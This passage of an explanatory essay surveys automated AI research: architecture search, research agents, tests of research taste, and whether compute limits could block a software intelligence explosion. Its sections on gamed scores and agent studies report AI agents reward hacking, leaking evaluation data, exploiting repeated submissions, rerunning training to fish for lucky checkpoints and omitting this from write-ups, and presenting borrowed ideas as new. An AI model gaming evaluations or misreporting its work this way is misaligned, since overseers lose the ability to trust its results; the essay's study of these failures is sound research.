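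### Searching for architectures

Architecture search applies the same loop to the layout of a neural network, and it predates language models that can write code. In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained one network to propose designs for others. They trained each proposed network on a small image-recognition task and used its accuracy as the reward. The search tried 12,800 designs, using 800 graphics processors at a time. Later methods needed less computation because designs shared parameters instead of each being trained from scratch. But in 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that picking designs at random, while still sharing parameters, did about as well as a leading method. Much of the apparent success had come from people choosing a good range of designs to search.

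Researchers also extended the search to the rules by which networks learn. Srikanth and colleagues point to AutoML-Zero (2020), which searched over programs that implement learning algorithms, and to the work that produced Lion (2023), a rule for updating a network's parameters.

Recent claims are broader. According to an article by the technology site New Atlas, ASI-Evolve's developers describe it as the first unified framework to demonstrate AI-driven discovery in training data, architectures and learning algorithms. It adds a store of human knowledge to the evolutionary loop, along with an analyser that turns experimental results into lessons for later rounds. If one system can improve all three, discoveries in one area could help with the others, but they might not improve a frontier model.

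Scale is the main obstacle. A search can't train thousands of full-size models, so it ranks designs on small ones, and the ranking can change with size. Suppose design A has a 5% lower error than design B in a small test, so a search that scores only small models discards B. If each tenfold increase in training compute cuts A's error by 10% and B's by 12%, B overtakes A at about 190 times the compute of the small test. At 10,000 times, B's error is almost 4% lower than A's.

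A small test can also favor the wrong design. A design that learns quickly from a little data may perform best in a short run but level off in a long one. Another may train reliably when it is small but become unstable when it is large. Researchers can reduce these risks by testing each design at several sizes and extrapolating, but that takes more compute for every candidate, and the extrapolation may still be wrong.

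Automated search may well have refined the Transformer, which people designed in 2017, but nearly a decade of trying hasn't produced a replacement that frontier developers use. Kernels are easier to improve this way because a search can time each candidate on the chip and at the size it is meant for, while a small network's score only predicts how the same architecture will perform in a large one.

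### Gamed scores and hidden tests

Even an exact measurement can mislead if it covers too little. Srikanth and colleagues tested this with kernels, which weren't among the tasks used to select AIDE² agents. Each agent optimised kernels for speed in isolation. The researchers then used those kernels to train complete models and measured how much of the speedup remained. They found reward hacking in 55% of cases for the starting agent and 32% for AIDE₈₅.

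This improvement is encouraging because nobody had selected for it. Hidden scores may have favoured agents that look for robust solutions, and AIDE₈₅ reminds its model to prefer solutions that generalise. But the test had only 38 cases, so the difference between AIDE₈₅ and the production agent, at 39%, is only about three cases. AIDE₈₅'s rate of almost a third is also still high for an agent whose output is supposed to go into the next model.

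The layout of the code can matter as much as the agent's habits. At the AI Engineer (2026) conference, Weco described a search for a better fraud detector. In one version, a single function received both the training data and the data used to check the result. Over 18 runs, the researchers found 13 instances in which the best programs had used information from the checking data. In the other version, the code had to learn from the training data before it could process anything else, and the researchers found no such instances.

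Hiding the answers doesn't always stop agents from gaming an evaluation. In Anthropic's experiments, research agents had no access to the correct labels and sent their predictions to a remote server, which returned a score. They still gamed the score, since an agent that can submit repeatedly can change one prediction at a time and see which changes help. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was extreme, at about ten over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks.

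Developers can avoid this leak by running a final test on data the search never used. Shin (2026), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, had agents search for better ways to combine economic forecasts, then evaluated the winning methods on data held back until the search was over. Several independent searches found methods that improved on the original study's benchmarks, and the final test helped separate robust improvements from flukes. But a final test is no longer independent once developers use its results to choose what to try next.

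### The cost of checking candidates

In AIDE², testing a rewrite costs far more than proposing it, because each new agent must complete a set of research tasks several times. Srikanth and colleagues therefore used an expensive model, Claude Opus 4.7, to propose rewrites and a cheaper one, Gemini 3 Flash, for the agents under test. The run took almost two hours per candidate. The Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run took about two weeks, or roughly four hours per new agent, even with two rounds running in parallel.

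The compute AlphaEvolve needs to score a candidate depends on the problem. Some candidates take seconds, but Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend around 100 compute-hours on one. At that rate, a search over 2,000 candidates would use 200,000 compute-hours.

Developers save money by testing in stages. AlphaEvolve runs small or easy tests first and the main ones only if a candidate looks promising. If the first stage costs 1% as much as the full test and removes 90% of the candidates, the average cost per candidate falls to 11% of the full test's cost. The Darwin Gödel Machine similarly tested agents on ten tasks first and used 200 only for the strongest. Testing in stages risks rejecting an unusual design that would have done well on the full test.

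Because test results are noisy, smaller improvements take more test runs to detect. The seven accepted rewrites in AIDE² raised the grade by an average of about 0.011 each. Detecting a gain half that size with the same confidence takes about four times as many test runs, however fast the proposer is. With too few runs, the outer loop may accept a rewrite that scored well by chance and build all later rewrites on it.

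People do some of the work before a search begins. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the company could set up most of its mathematical experiments within hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used the AlphaEvolve system, describes many months of work to find the constraints and scores that would steer it towards valid solutions. The experts often recognised a missing requirement only when they saw the early results.

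The score may eventually stop being useful, because once every new agent passes all the tests, it no longer shows which is better. Chen and colleagues call improvement against a fixed outside evaluator "bounded self-refinement" and expect it to converge. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes a method, developed by researchers at Cambridge, NVIDIA and Flower Labs, that is intended to avoid this ceiling and reduce computing costs. Srikanth and colleagues also cite work in which the evaluators evolve along with the agents. Such evaluators could keep supplying harder tests, but the feedback would be partly self-referential.

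## Agents that run research projects

AlphaEvolve and AIDE² search for whatever scores best on a measure that people have set. A researcher also has to choose the question, design the experiments and decide what the results mean. Agents that could do all of that would take over the part of AI research that people still direct.

### What an experiment can correct

Suppose an agent suspects that language models learn faster if training starts with short documents. It trains one small model on short documents first and another on the same documents in random order. The first ends up with 0.3% less error, and this measurement is external feedback on the agent's idea.

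Most of the agent's other decisions are not corrected this way. The difference may be noise, so the agent has to decide whether to repeat the runs. If there had been no difference, it would have to decide whether to drop the idea or only this version of it. In the write-up, it chooses which runs to report and how much to claim. Nothing in the experiment can show that document order was worth studying, which becomes clear, if at all, when other researchers use or ignore the finding.

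Chen and colleagues therefore divide the choice of research direction into two problems. A better verifier makes it easier to check whether a direction succeeded, but it doesn't help decide which directions are worth evaluating.

### Weak models supervising strong ones

Anthropic's best-known test of research agents, from April 2026, concerns a safety problem. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. As a stand-in, researchers have a weak model label examples and train a stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. The aim is for the strong model to do as well as if it had trained on correct labels. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

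$$\text{PGR}=\frac{s-s_{\text{weak}}}{s_{\text{ceiling}}-s_{\text{weak}}}$$

Here $s$ is the strong model's accuracy, $s_{\text{weak}}$ is the weak model's, and $s_{\text{ceiling}}$ is what the strong model achieves with correct labels. If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a PGR of 0.23 means the strong model is right about 65% of the time.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two small Qwen models to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, a total of 800 agent-hours, and recovered 97%. The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

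The agents proposed the methods and designed the experiments themselves. One of their simpler ideas was to train mainly on examples where the weak model had given similar texts the same label. The agents did better without a prescribed workflow, because they could test a doubtful assumption with a small experiment before running a full one.

People still supplied research directions as well as the problem and the scoring rule. Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different, loosely worded direction. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as training the strong model on its own labels, and their scores rose more slowly and ended lower.

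The 97% also somewhat overstates the agents' performance, since these are the agents mentioned earlier that gamed their score through repeated submissions. In an extreme case, an agent trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and built on it. Results on new data are better evidence. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap in judging mathematics answers and 47% in judging code, which was still double the human baseline. A second method worked for mathematics but failed for code. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, performance improved by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they applied the method badly, but they also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data the agents used to develop them.

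### Reinventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a similar test by Epoch AI with a much higher standard for success. Agents had to invent a new post-training method. The standard was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access.

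GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method slowed training considerably. At equal training time, it achieved 15%, apparently by adapting known methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. This result may understate what Anthropic's technology can do, because the company deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research.

Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overstated their results. The scoring was external, but both models repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best ones. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate their scores. If runs of a useless method vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will score about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's didn't mention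 them at all. Both write-ups also presented borrowed or ineffective ideas as new.

Knowing the answer helped only to a limited extent. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had evidently memorised details of SDPO, got the highest score with a partial reconstruction of it. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments. Neither fully matched the original. An agent that can't tell whether an idea or its implementation is at fault will drop good ideas that do badly in the first few tests.

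### Judged by the original authors

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents no score to improve. They chose two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when tables of new data differ from what a model expects. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 for model calls, and GPU credits. One of each original paper's authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

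The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one bug in the scaffold. Nine of the researchers' eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

The papers nevertheless scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled the authors' own early ideas. But the agents abandoned them, starting with the most ambitious, after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few ways to detect changed data, failed, and concluded that no method of that kind could work, which the reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

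The agents also had AI reviewers, whose criticisms overlapped heavily with the experts'. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again with a different approach, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it made many of the same mistakes, though it used up its budget in just over two days.

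Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. But they published the reviews, and the faults the reviewers found are specific enough for others to check.

### Why the results differ

Anthropic's agents succeeded despite running on an older model than those in the other two tests, partly because the human bar was lower. They had to beat two people who had spent a week tuning existing methods. Owen and Bye compared their agents with a successful published method, and Kirgis and colleagues compared theirs with work that had taken months. Published methods are also selected from many attempts, most of which never become papers. A typical human team given 3,000 GPU-hours and told to invent something as good as SDPO might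 well fail too.

The feedback differed even more. In Anthropic's project, each training run took less than two hours, a server scored every submission, and known methods had closed only a quarter of the gap. An agent with mediocre judgment could try many ideas and keep the one that scored best. Epoch's agents also had a score, but they started from a strong method, so real gains were harder to find and easier to confuse with luck. In the NeurIPS projects, the agents had to decide for themselves what counted as progress.

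More resources probably would not have rescued those projects, since much of the budget was left. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) likewise concludes that compute is not the bottleneck for agents that write research papers. The lack of a score may have made the agents more honest. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and the agents readily gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them, whereas the agents in the other two tests gamed their scores.

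Much useful research work is more open-ended than improving a fixed score but better defined than answering an open question. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol worked from a fairly underspecified prompt. OpenAI says this saved its researchers several weeks. The agent had to make many choices, but people had already decided that the model was worth building, and post-training follows recipes that the company knows.

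### Reviews as a substitute for a score

If AI reviewers can spot bad research, agents could train on their verdicts. In the NeurIPS projects, the agents' internal reviewer never recommended acceptance, and Kirgis and colleagues take this as a sign that models may judge research better than they produce it. But both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

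The AI reviewers were also too lenient. The internal reviewer mostly returned a "weak reject" where the experts saw no case for acceptance. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents relied too heavily on its verdict. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* warns against trusting that tool alone. Leniency is a serious flaw in a training signal because agents would learn to stop at the quality the reviewer accepts.

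Human peer review is more independent but very noisy. NeurIPS tested its review process in 2014 and 2021 by having two committees judge the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. Isolated acceptances of AI-written papers are therefore weak evidence that AI agents can do good research. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted, and need not disclose the rejections.

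Averaging over many reviews would reduce the noise in the scores, but reviewers have only a few hours per paper and don't usually check every technical detail. An agent trained on their scores would learn to write papers that look right after a few hours of reading. Researchers who ran the original studies are much harder to fool because they have spent months on the same question. But a thorough review takes them days, which is far too long for a loop that needs thousands of reviews.

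### Measuring research taste

Research taste is skill in choosing which problems, experiments and results deserve attention. Anthropic made the most direct attempt to measure it in models, using 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher took a detour that later proved unhelpful. Various Claude models were given the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's proposal or the human's choice was better. It preferred the proposals of Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and those of Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time.

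Anthropic picked moments when the human had gone wrong, so even an unremarkable suggestion had a good chance of being better. The 51% therefore doesn't mean that Opus 4.5 had reached human level. At another 127 moments, where the human's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

Together, the two samples give a rough overall comparison. If a fifth of all decisions are detours and the rest are strong moves, a model that wins 64% of the detours and 20% of the rest wins about 29% overall. It would match the researchers only if about two thirds of their decisions were detours. A model with that record could still be valuable as a second opinion if someone can tell when it's right.

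The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative because all the models were tested on the same moments. With 129 cases, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. However, nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge knew how the human's choice had turned out but had to guess how the model's would have.

Other evidence also suggests that models differ in research taste. The company Prime Intellect ran several models on an optimisation task and found large differences in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results, but none of them produced a fundamentally new method. In November 2026, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reported that five models fell below the target on its set of 25 research challenges, in which agents design their own experiments and metrics.

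These tests measure different things under the same name. Agents often start with sensible ideas. *InnoGym*, a benchmark for innovation, found that some agents produce novel approaches but implement them too unreliably to gain much. In the studies by Epoch and by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' clearest weakness was deciding what to do after a disappointing result.

### The case for a lasting human bottleneck

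The most important research decisions get the least feedback. Anthropic acknowledges that ideas on the scale of the Transformer arrive years apart, so a model has very few examples from which to learn to recognise the next one. An agent can practise fixing a training run thousands of times, but no laboratory can repeat a decade of AI research to see whether another direction would have worked better.

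Training on outcomes may also narrow the range of ideas. *Trend 6 — RSI for ML research itself*, a digest of conference papers, describes an experiment in which this happened to a model trained with reinforcement learning to propose research ideas. Two boilerplate solutions accounted for 51 of 128 sampled ideas at the start of training and 119 by the end. Safe ideas earn a steady reward, while bold ones usually earn nothing, even if their rare successes would be worth far more to the field.

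If this weakness persists, human labour will limit the pace of research. Cunningham and colleagues point out that extra computing power for agents is worth less when agents can do only some parts of research and human labour is scarce. If choosing directions took a researcher 8% of the original work and agents did the other 92% almost instantly, the researcher could direct at most 12.5 times as many projects as before. If misleading write-ups meant that people also had to spend 12% of the original work on checking, the limit would fall to five times as many.

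### The case for taste as one more skill

Anthropic replies that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, rather than from rare flashes of insight, and that agents are already good at this. Taste might also be an ability that models lack for a time and then acquire, as they did with explaining why a joke is funny. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's assessment of research at Anthropic found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, where taste matters least.

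Wen and colleagues go further and ask whether research needs taste or just diverse ideas. Several directions they had expected to fail worked well for their agents. If each idea takes little time and compute to test, a laboratory can try a hundred without knowing in advance which is best. This fits their own project, where training runs take two hours, but the argument weakens as experiments need more time and compute, because a laboratory that can run only three has to choose them well.

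The start-up Inherent says it has already used reinforcement learning to train research taste into a 27-billion-parameter model. According to SnipVote's *Inherent, founded by DeepMind alumni, says its AI ‘teammate’ just outperformed Anthropic* (2026), the model replicates research papers better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Replicating a paper takes skill in choosing experiments, but the question and the right answer are already known.

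### What it costs to learn from experiments

*RL Training for LLM Agents on Live Task Improvement Loops*, a small project, shows that a model may learn little from each experiment. A 14-billion-parameter model edited training code and earned rewards based on the results. After nearly 5,000 attempts (38 rounds of 128), it had improved the code's result by 1.8%. The best of 50 attempts by the same model without this training achieved a 1.7% improvement. Another method in the project reached 2.3%, so part of the problem may be how the model learned from its results.

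Those experiments were tiny. OpenRSI, which is building a benchmark from real model-development projects, lists tasks that need between 5,815 and 20,864 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips per run. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, each final score would cost roughly $12,000 to $42,000. Repeating the 5,000 attempts on OpenRSI's pretraining task, at 18,432 chip-hours each, would cost about $180 million. If each round took a week, the 38 rounds would take almost nine months. Each score would also reflect hundreds of decisions, with little indication of which ones had affected it.

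AI companies can get more training data from the experiments they already run. Wen and colleagues note that agents automatically record their failures and dead ends, which researchers rarely publish, and that later agents could train on these logs. Anthropic's comparison of next steps suggests another source of data, since a judge that knows how a session ended can grade many decisions within it. This grading takes few resources, but the judge has to guess how untried alternatives would have turned out, so the feedback would come partly from AI judgment instead of experimental results.

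Models may also come to need fewer experimental results to learn from. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which frontier models failed to get better at a complex board game even after 30 attempts with a notepad. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou reports that two Gemini 4 models and Claude Fable 5.2 now improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Human researchers also develop their judgment over a few dozen projects at most. An agent that learned this efficiently from its experiments would need far fewer of them, although a game finishes much sooner than a large training run and has a clearer result.

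## Computing power for experiments as a limit

An agent that learns from fewer experiments still needs chips to run them. Experiments supply most of the external feedback in software research, so a company with unlimited research labour might still advance only as fast as it can test ideas on its chips. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calls this the best objection to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, although he doesn't find it convincing.

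### How companies divide their compute

The final training run of a released model takes only a small part of its developer's compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, on top of $1.8 billion for running finished models. Only about 10% of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models. The totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors before the year ended, and Epoch had to estimate the cost of the training runs from the number of chips, the duration and rental prices. These estimates have wide ranges, but even if every one were at its upper end, GPT-4.5, the most expensive model, would have cost about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the $5 billion.

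*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) explains that the 90% includes generating synthetic data and training models that the company never releases, as well as experiments. The paper reports a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Companies behind the frontier can copy ideas that others have already tested, but these two evidently still had a lot to test themselves. All these figures measure spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending.

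Research agents now compete with experiments for the same chips. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of research compute used to run internal coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. OpenAI didn't publish the share, but it must have started at 1% or less to grow that much. The company cautions that such figures don't measure research progress.

Compute budgets are still growing, about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A software-only explosion would have to be much faster than that. The debate is therefore about how much progress could speed up if research labour multiplied while the number of chips stayed the same.

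### Substitutes, complements and ceilings

Economists usually analyse this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Let $K$ be the compute available for experiments and $L$ the research labour, whether people or AI supply it. Research effort is

$$F=\left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+(1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the weight on compute, and $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If $\sigma$ is close to zero, the inputs work only in nearly fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers, and extra researchers add almost nothing without extra experiments. If $\sigma$ is above one, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a shortage of experiments. If $\sigma$ is exactly one, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, $F=K^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$,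 in which every doubling of labour raises effort by the same percentage.

Below one, the inputs are complements and effort has a ceiling. Take equal weights, set compute at 1 and let $\sigma$ be 0.5. The formula then simplifies to

$$F=\frac{1}{0.5+0.5/L}$$

As $L$ grows, the second term in the denominator vanishes and $F$ approaches 2, so unlimited labour can only double research effort. With equal weights, the general ceiling is $2^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$, which is 32 when $\sigma$ is about 0.83. The table shows how much effort rises when labour grows and compute stays fixed.

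| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No ceiling |

The row for 0.7 matches an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Davidson reports that economists' estimates range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would put the ceiling between 2 and 100.

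A ceiling on effort also means that progress eventually slows, because once extra labour stops helping, effort stays constant while each new discovery takes more of it than the last. Progress could keep accelerating only if existing ideas alone were enough to sustain it, which studies of past software progress don't support.

Progress can fail to accelerate even without a ceiling. In the Cobb-Douglas case, a 1% rise in labour raises effort by only $1-\gamma$ percent, so the return to research effort, $r$, must be multiplied by $1-\gamma$. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, put compute's weight, $\gamma$, at about two thirds, based on how OpenAI divided its 2024 research budget between compute and staff. That cuts their central estimates of $r$ from the earlier range of 1.2 to 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6. Progress would then fade, even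 though more labour would always help. Eth and Davidson corrected less severely for fixed hardware, halving their range for $r$, which left room for acceleration.

Inferring compute's weight from OpenAI's budget assumes that OpenAI divided its money optimally. A company that was stockpiling chips for later, or that couldn't hire good researchers fast enough, would spend more on compute than the compute was currently worth for research.

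### What company budgets reveal

Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity for AI research itself in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected 27 yearly observations from DeepMind (2014 to 2024), OpenAI (from 2016), Anthropic (from 2022) and DeepSeek (from 2023). Over those years, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If a company minimises its costs, the elasticity $\sigma$ is the percentage by which its ratio of compute to staff rises when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages.

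The companies responded to cheaper compute by buying much more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu's first estimate of $\sigma$ was therefore 2.58, which implies that compute and labour are strong substitutes.

But as models grow, a useful experiment may need more compute. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, calculated as its research compute divided by the compute it used to train its models. The estimate of $\sigma$ fell to −0.10. In theory, $\sigma$ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which labour and experiments are perfect complements.

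An invented example shows how the same purchases can support both conclusions. Suppose compute becomes half as expensive relative to wages, and a company buys six times as much per researcher. Then $\sigma$ is 2.6. Now suppose that a frontier model also takes ten times as much compute as before. Each near-frontier experiment then costs five times as much relative to wages, but the company runs only 40% fewer per researcher, so $\sigma$ is 0.3. The company therefore looks able to substitute compute for researchers easily if it needs raw compute, but not if it needs experiments at the frontier.

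The result for near-frontier experiments also depends heavily on a guess. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. Using the wrong ratio would not distort the result if the true ratio had stayed constant. But applying one ratio throughout also means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data, so all the variation in experiments per employee comes from headcount. The headcounts include sales and operations staff, and some of the wages come from job advertisements.

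Whitfill and Wu re-estimated both versions in several ways. The version with near-frontier experiments always gave a value near or below zero. The version with raw compute gave 1.49 for the years since 2020 and 2.30 for DeepMind alone, where the wage data are best, but 0.89 when they changed how they calculated the price of compute. With equal weights, 0.89 implies a ceiling of roughly 300, which is too high to matter early in an explosion. The margin of error also includes values that imply no ceiling.

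Both researchers later worked on the study by Cunningham and colleagues, which describes these findings as inconclusive. Chan and colleagues likewise call the evidence mixed. They think the limited data rule out a software-driven explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but that it's unclear whether experiments have to grow that much.

More recently, OpenAI gave its coding agents a larger share of its chips as they became more productive. This suggests that agents can substitute for experiments, because if the two were strong complements, more productive agents would need a smaller share of the chips, leaving more for experiments. But the agents were also taking over work from people, which alone would be a reason to give them more chips.

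### Stretching a fixed stock of chips

Davidson first responds to the bottleneck objection by arguing that estimates from factories are a poor guide. They typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas automated research could multiply labour by many thousands. Studies of longer periods also tend to find higher elasticities, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise production around whatever becomes abundant. AI researchers who think fast might reorganise their work within weeks. This is a good reason to distrust the factory estimates, but not to assume that the true elasticity is higher, since substitution could also get harder far outside the observed range. A company would also need experiments to test whether its new way of doing research worked.

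He next argues that researchers can run smaller experiments. If a test with a thousandth of the compute predicts the result at full size, the same chips can test a thousand times as many ideas. Whitfill and Wu's model allows for this, but the thousandfold gain raises the level of research effort only once and doesn't change whether progress accelerates. Experiments would have to keep shrinking relative to frontier models to keep up with growing research labour. That's possible if AI gets steadily better at predicting large results from small ones, but below some size an experiment is no longer informative about large models.

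AI could also choose its experiments better, design them more carefully and stop the hopeless ones early. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as the best one there. The median answer was six times. If that's right, intelligence can replace a lot of compute even within the human range, and factory data don't measure the effect of workers becoming smarter. But it's a guess by eight people, and better selection can only eliminate waste. If researchers currently learn something they need from one experiment in ten, perfect selection would make the same chips at most ten times as productive. The agents tested by Epoch and by Kirgis and colleagues were also weak at this kind of judgment.

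Davidson's most important reply concerns efficiency. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers, but it can also run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Both inputs double, and so does effort:

$$F(2K,2L)=2F(K,L)$$

This holds for any elasticity of substitution because the proportions of the inputs don't change. The ceiling depended on one input being fixed, and here neither is.

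The argument requires efficiency gains to reach experiments as well as agents, and many won't. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with autonomously making several improvements to how the company runs finished models. These make agents cheaper to run, but they help with training experiments only by freeing chips. On the 2024 figures, OpenAI could have increased its research and development compute by only 36% even if running finished models had cost nothing.

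The other condition is that experiments at a given level of capability remain useful. If companies always need to test ideas near the frontier, and use each efficiency gain to train a more capable frontier model with the same compute, each experiment still takes as much compute as before. A company could avoid this for a while by holding its target capability constant and reducing the compute needed to reach it. It would then have far more AI researchers, but they would be no more capable.

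Davidson responds to the worry about near-frontier experiments by pointing to the past decade, when training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. As a result, the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell sharply. If progress depended on them, he argues, it should have slowed, but it didn't. This is strong evidence against near-perfect complements, provided the measured progress came from new ideas. If some of it came from the growth of training runs themselves, that growth could have hidden a slowdown in research.

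Finally, he points out that progress needs only one route to stay open. Better scaffolds or better data might advance AI even if architecture research stalled for lack of chips. However, these routes also need compute, since AI companies have to generate the data and run the agents that test each scaffold.

Davidson thinks $\sigma$ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1, largely because lower values imply ceilings he finds implausible. He can't believe that trillions of superintelligent researchers would make progress less than ten times as fast, though he concedes that a sceptic could accept this. He expects the exact value within this range to matter little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. In the table above, however, the difference is already threefold at 1,000 times the labour, so compute could start to hold back progress earlier than that. He tentatively estimates a 10–40% chance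 that software alone could deliver the equivalent of 100,000 times as much training compute in under a year.

### Gains that need large training runs

Past algorithmic progress is a weaker guide to the future if better algorithms helped mainly because training runs were growing. Earlier work estimated that algorithmic progress made language models about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of that gain. They removed well-known innovations, such as newer activation functions and ways of encoding word order, from a small Transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most innovations saved less than half the compute. Together, all those tested, including the move to the Transformer itself, made training 7.9 times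 as efficient. Multiplying the individual gains would have given 21.7, so the innovations' effects partly overlapped. Even with a generous allowance for untested innovations, the total gain at small scale was less than 100-fold.

Most of the missing gain seems to depend on model size. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs, the older type of network that Transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The researchers extrapolate a factor of about 77 at 2017 training budgets, and the gap keeps widening as budgets grow.

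A second gain of this kind came from changing how developers divide compute between model size and training data. An influential 2020 rule favoured larger models, while the 2022 Chinchilla rule favoured scaling up both equally. The two are about equally efficient at the sizes where researchers had tested the first rule, but the Chinchilla rule is more efficient for larger models. Together, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale.

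Progress measured this way can continue without any new ideas. A company that adopted the Transformer in 2017 and then only bought more chips would have seen its advantage over an LSTM rise every year, without improving on the 2017 Transformer at all. Cunningham and colleagues cite rates from this work of 2.5× a year at frontier scale and 1.5× a year at small scale, for pretraining only. If research effort triples every year, $r$ is about 0.8 at the frontier rate and 0.4 at the small-scale rate. Their own calibration uses a rate of 3× a year, which gives an $r$ of 1.

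Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with a deliberately extreme model. The usual assumption is that capability is the product of algorithm quality $A$ and training compute $T$, so better algorithms can always replace chips. Suppose instead that

$$C=\min(A,T)\times T$$

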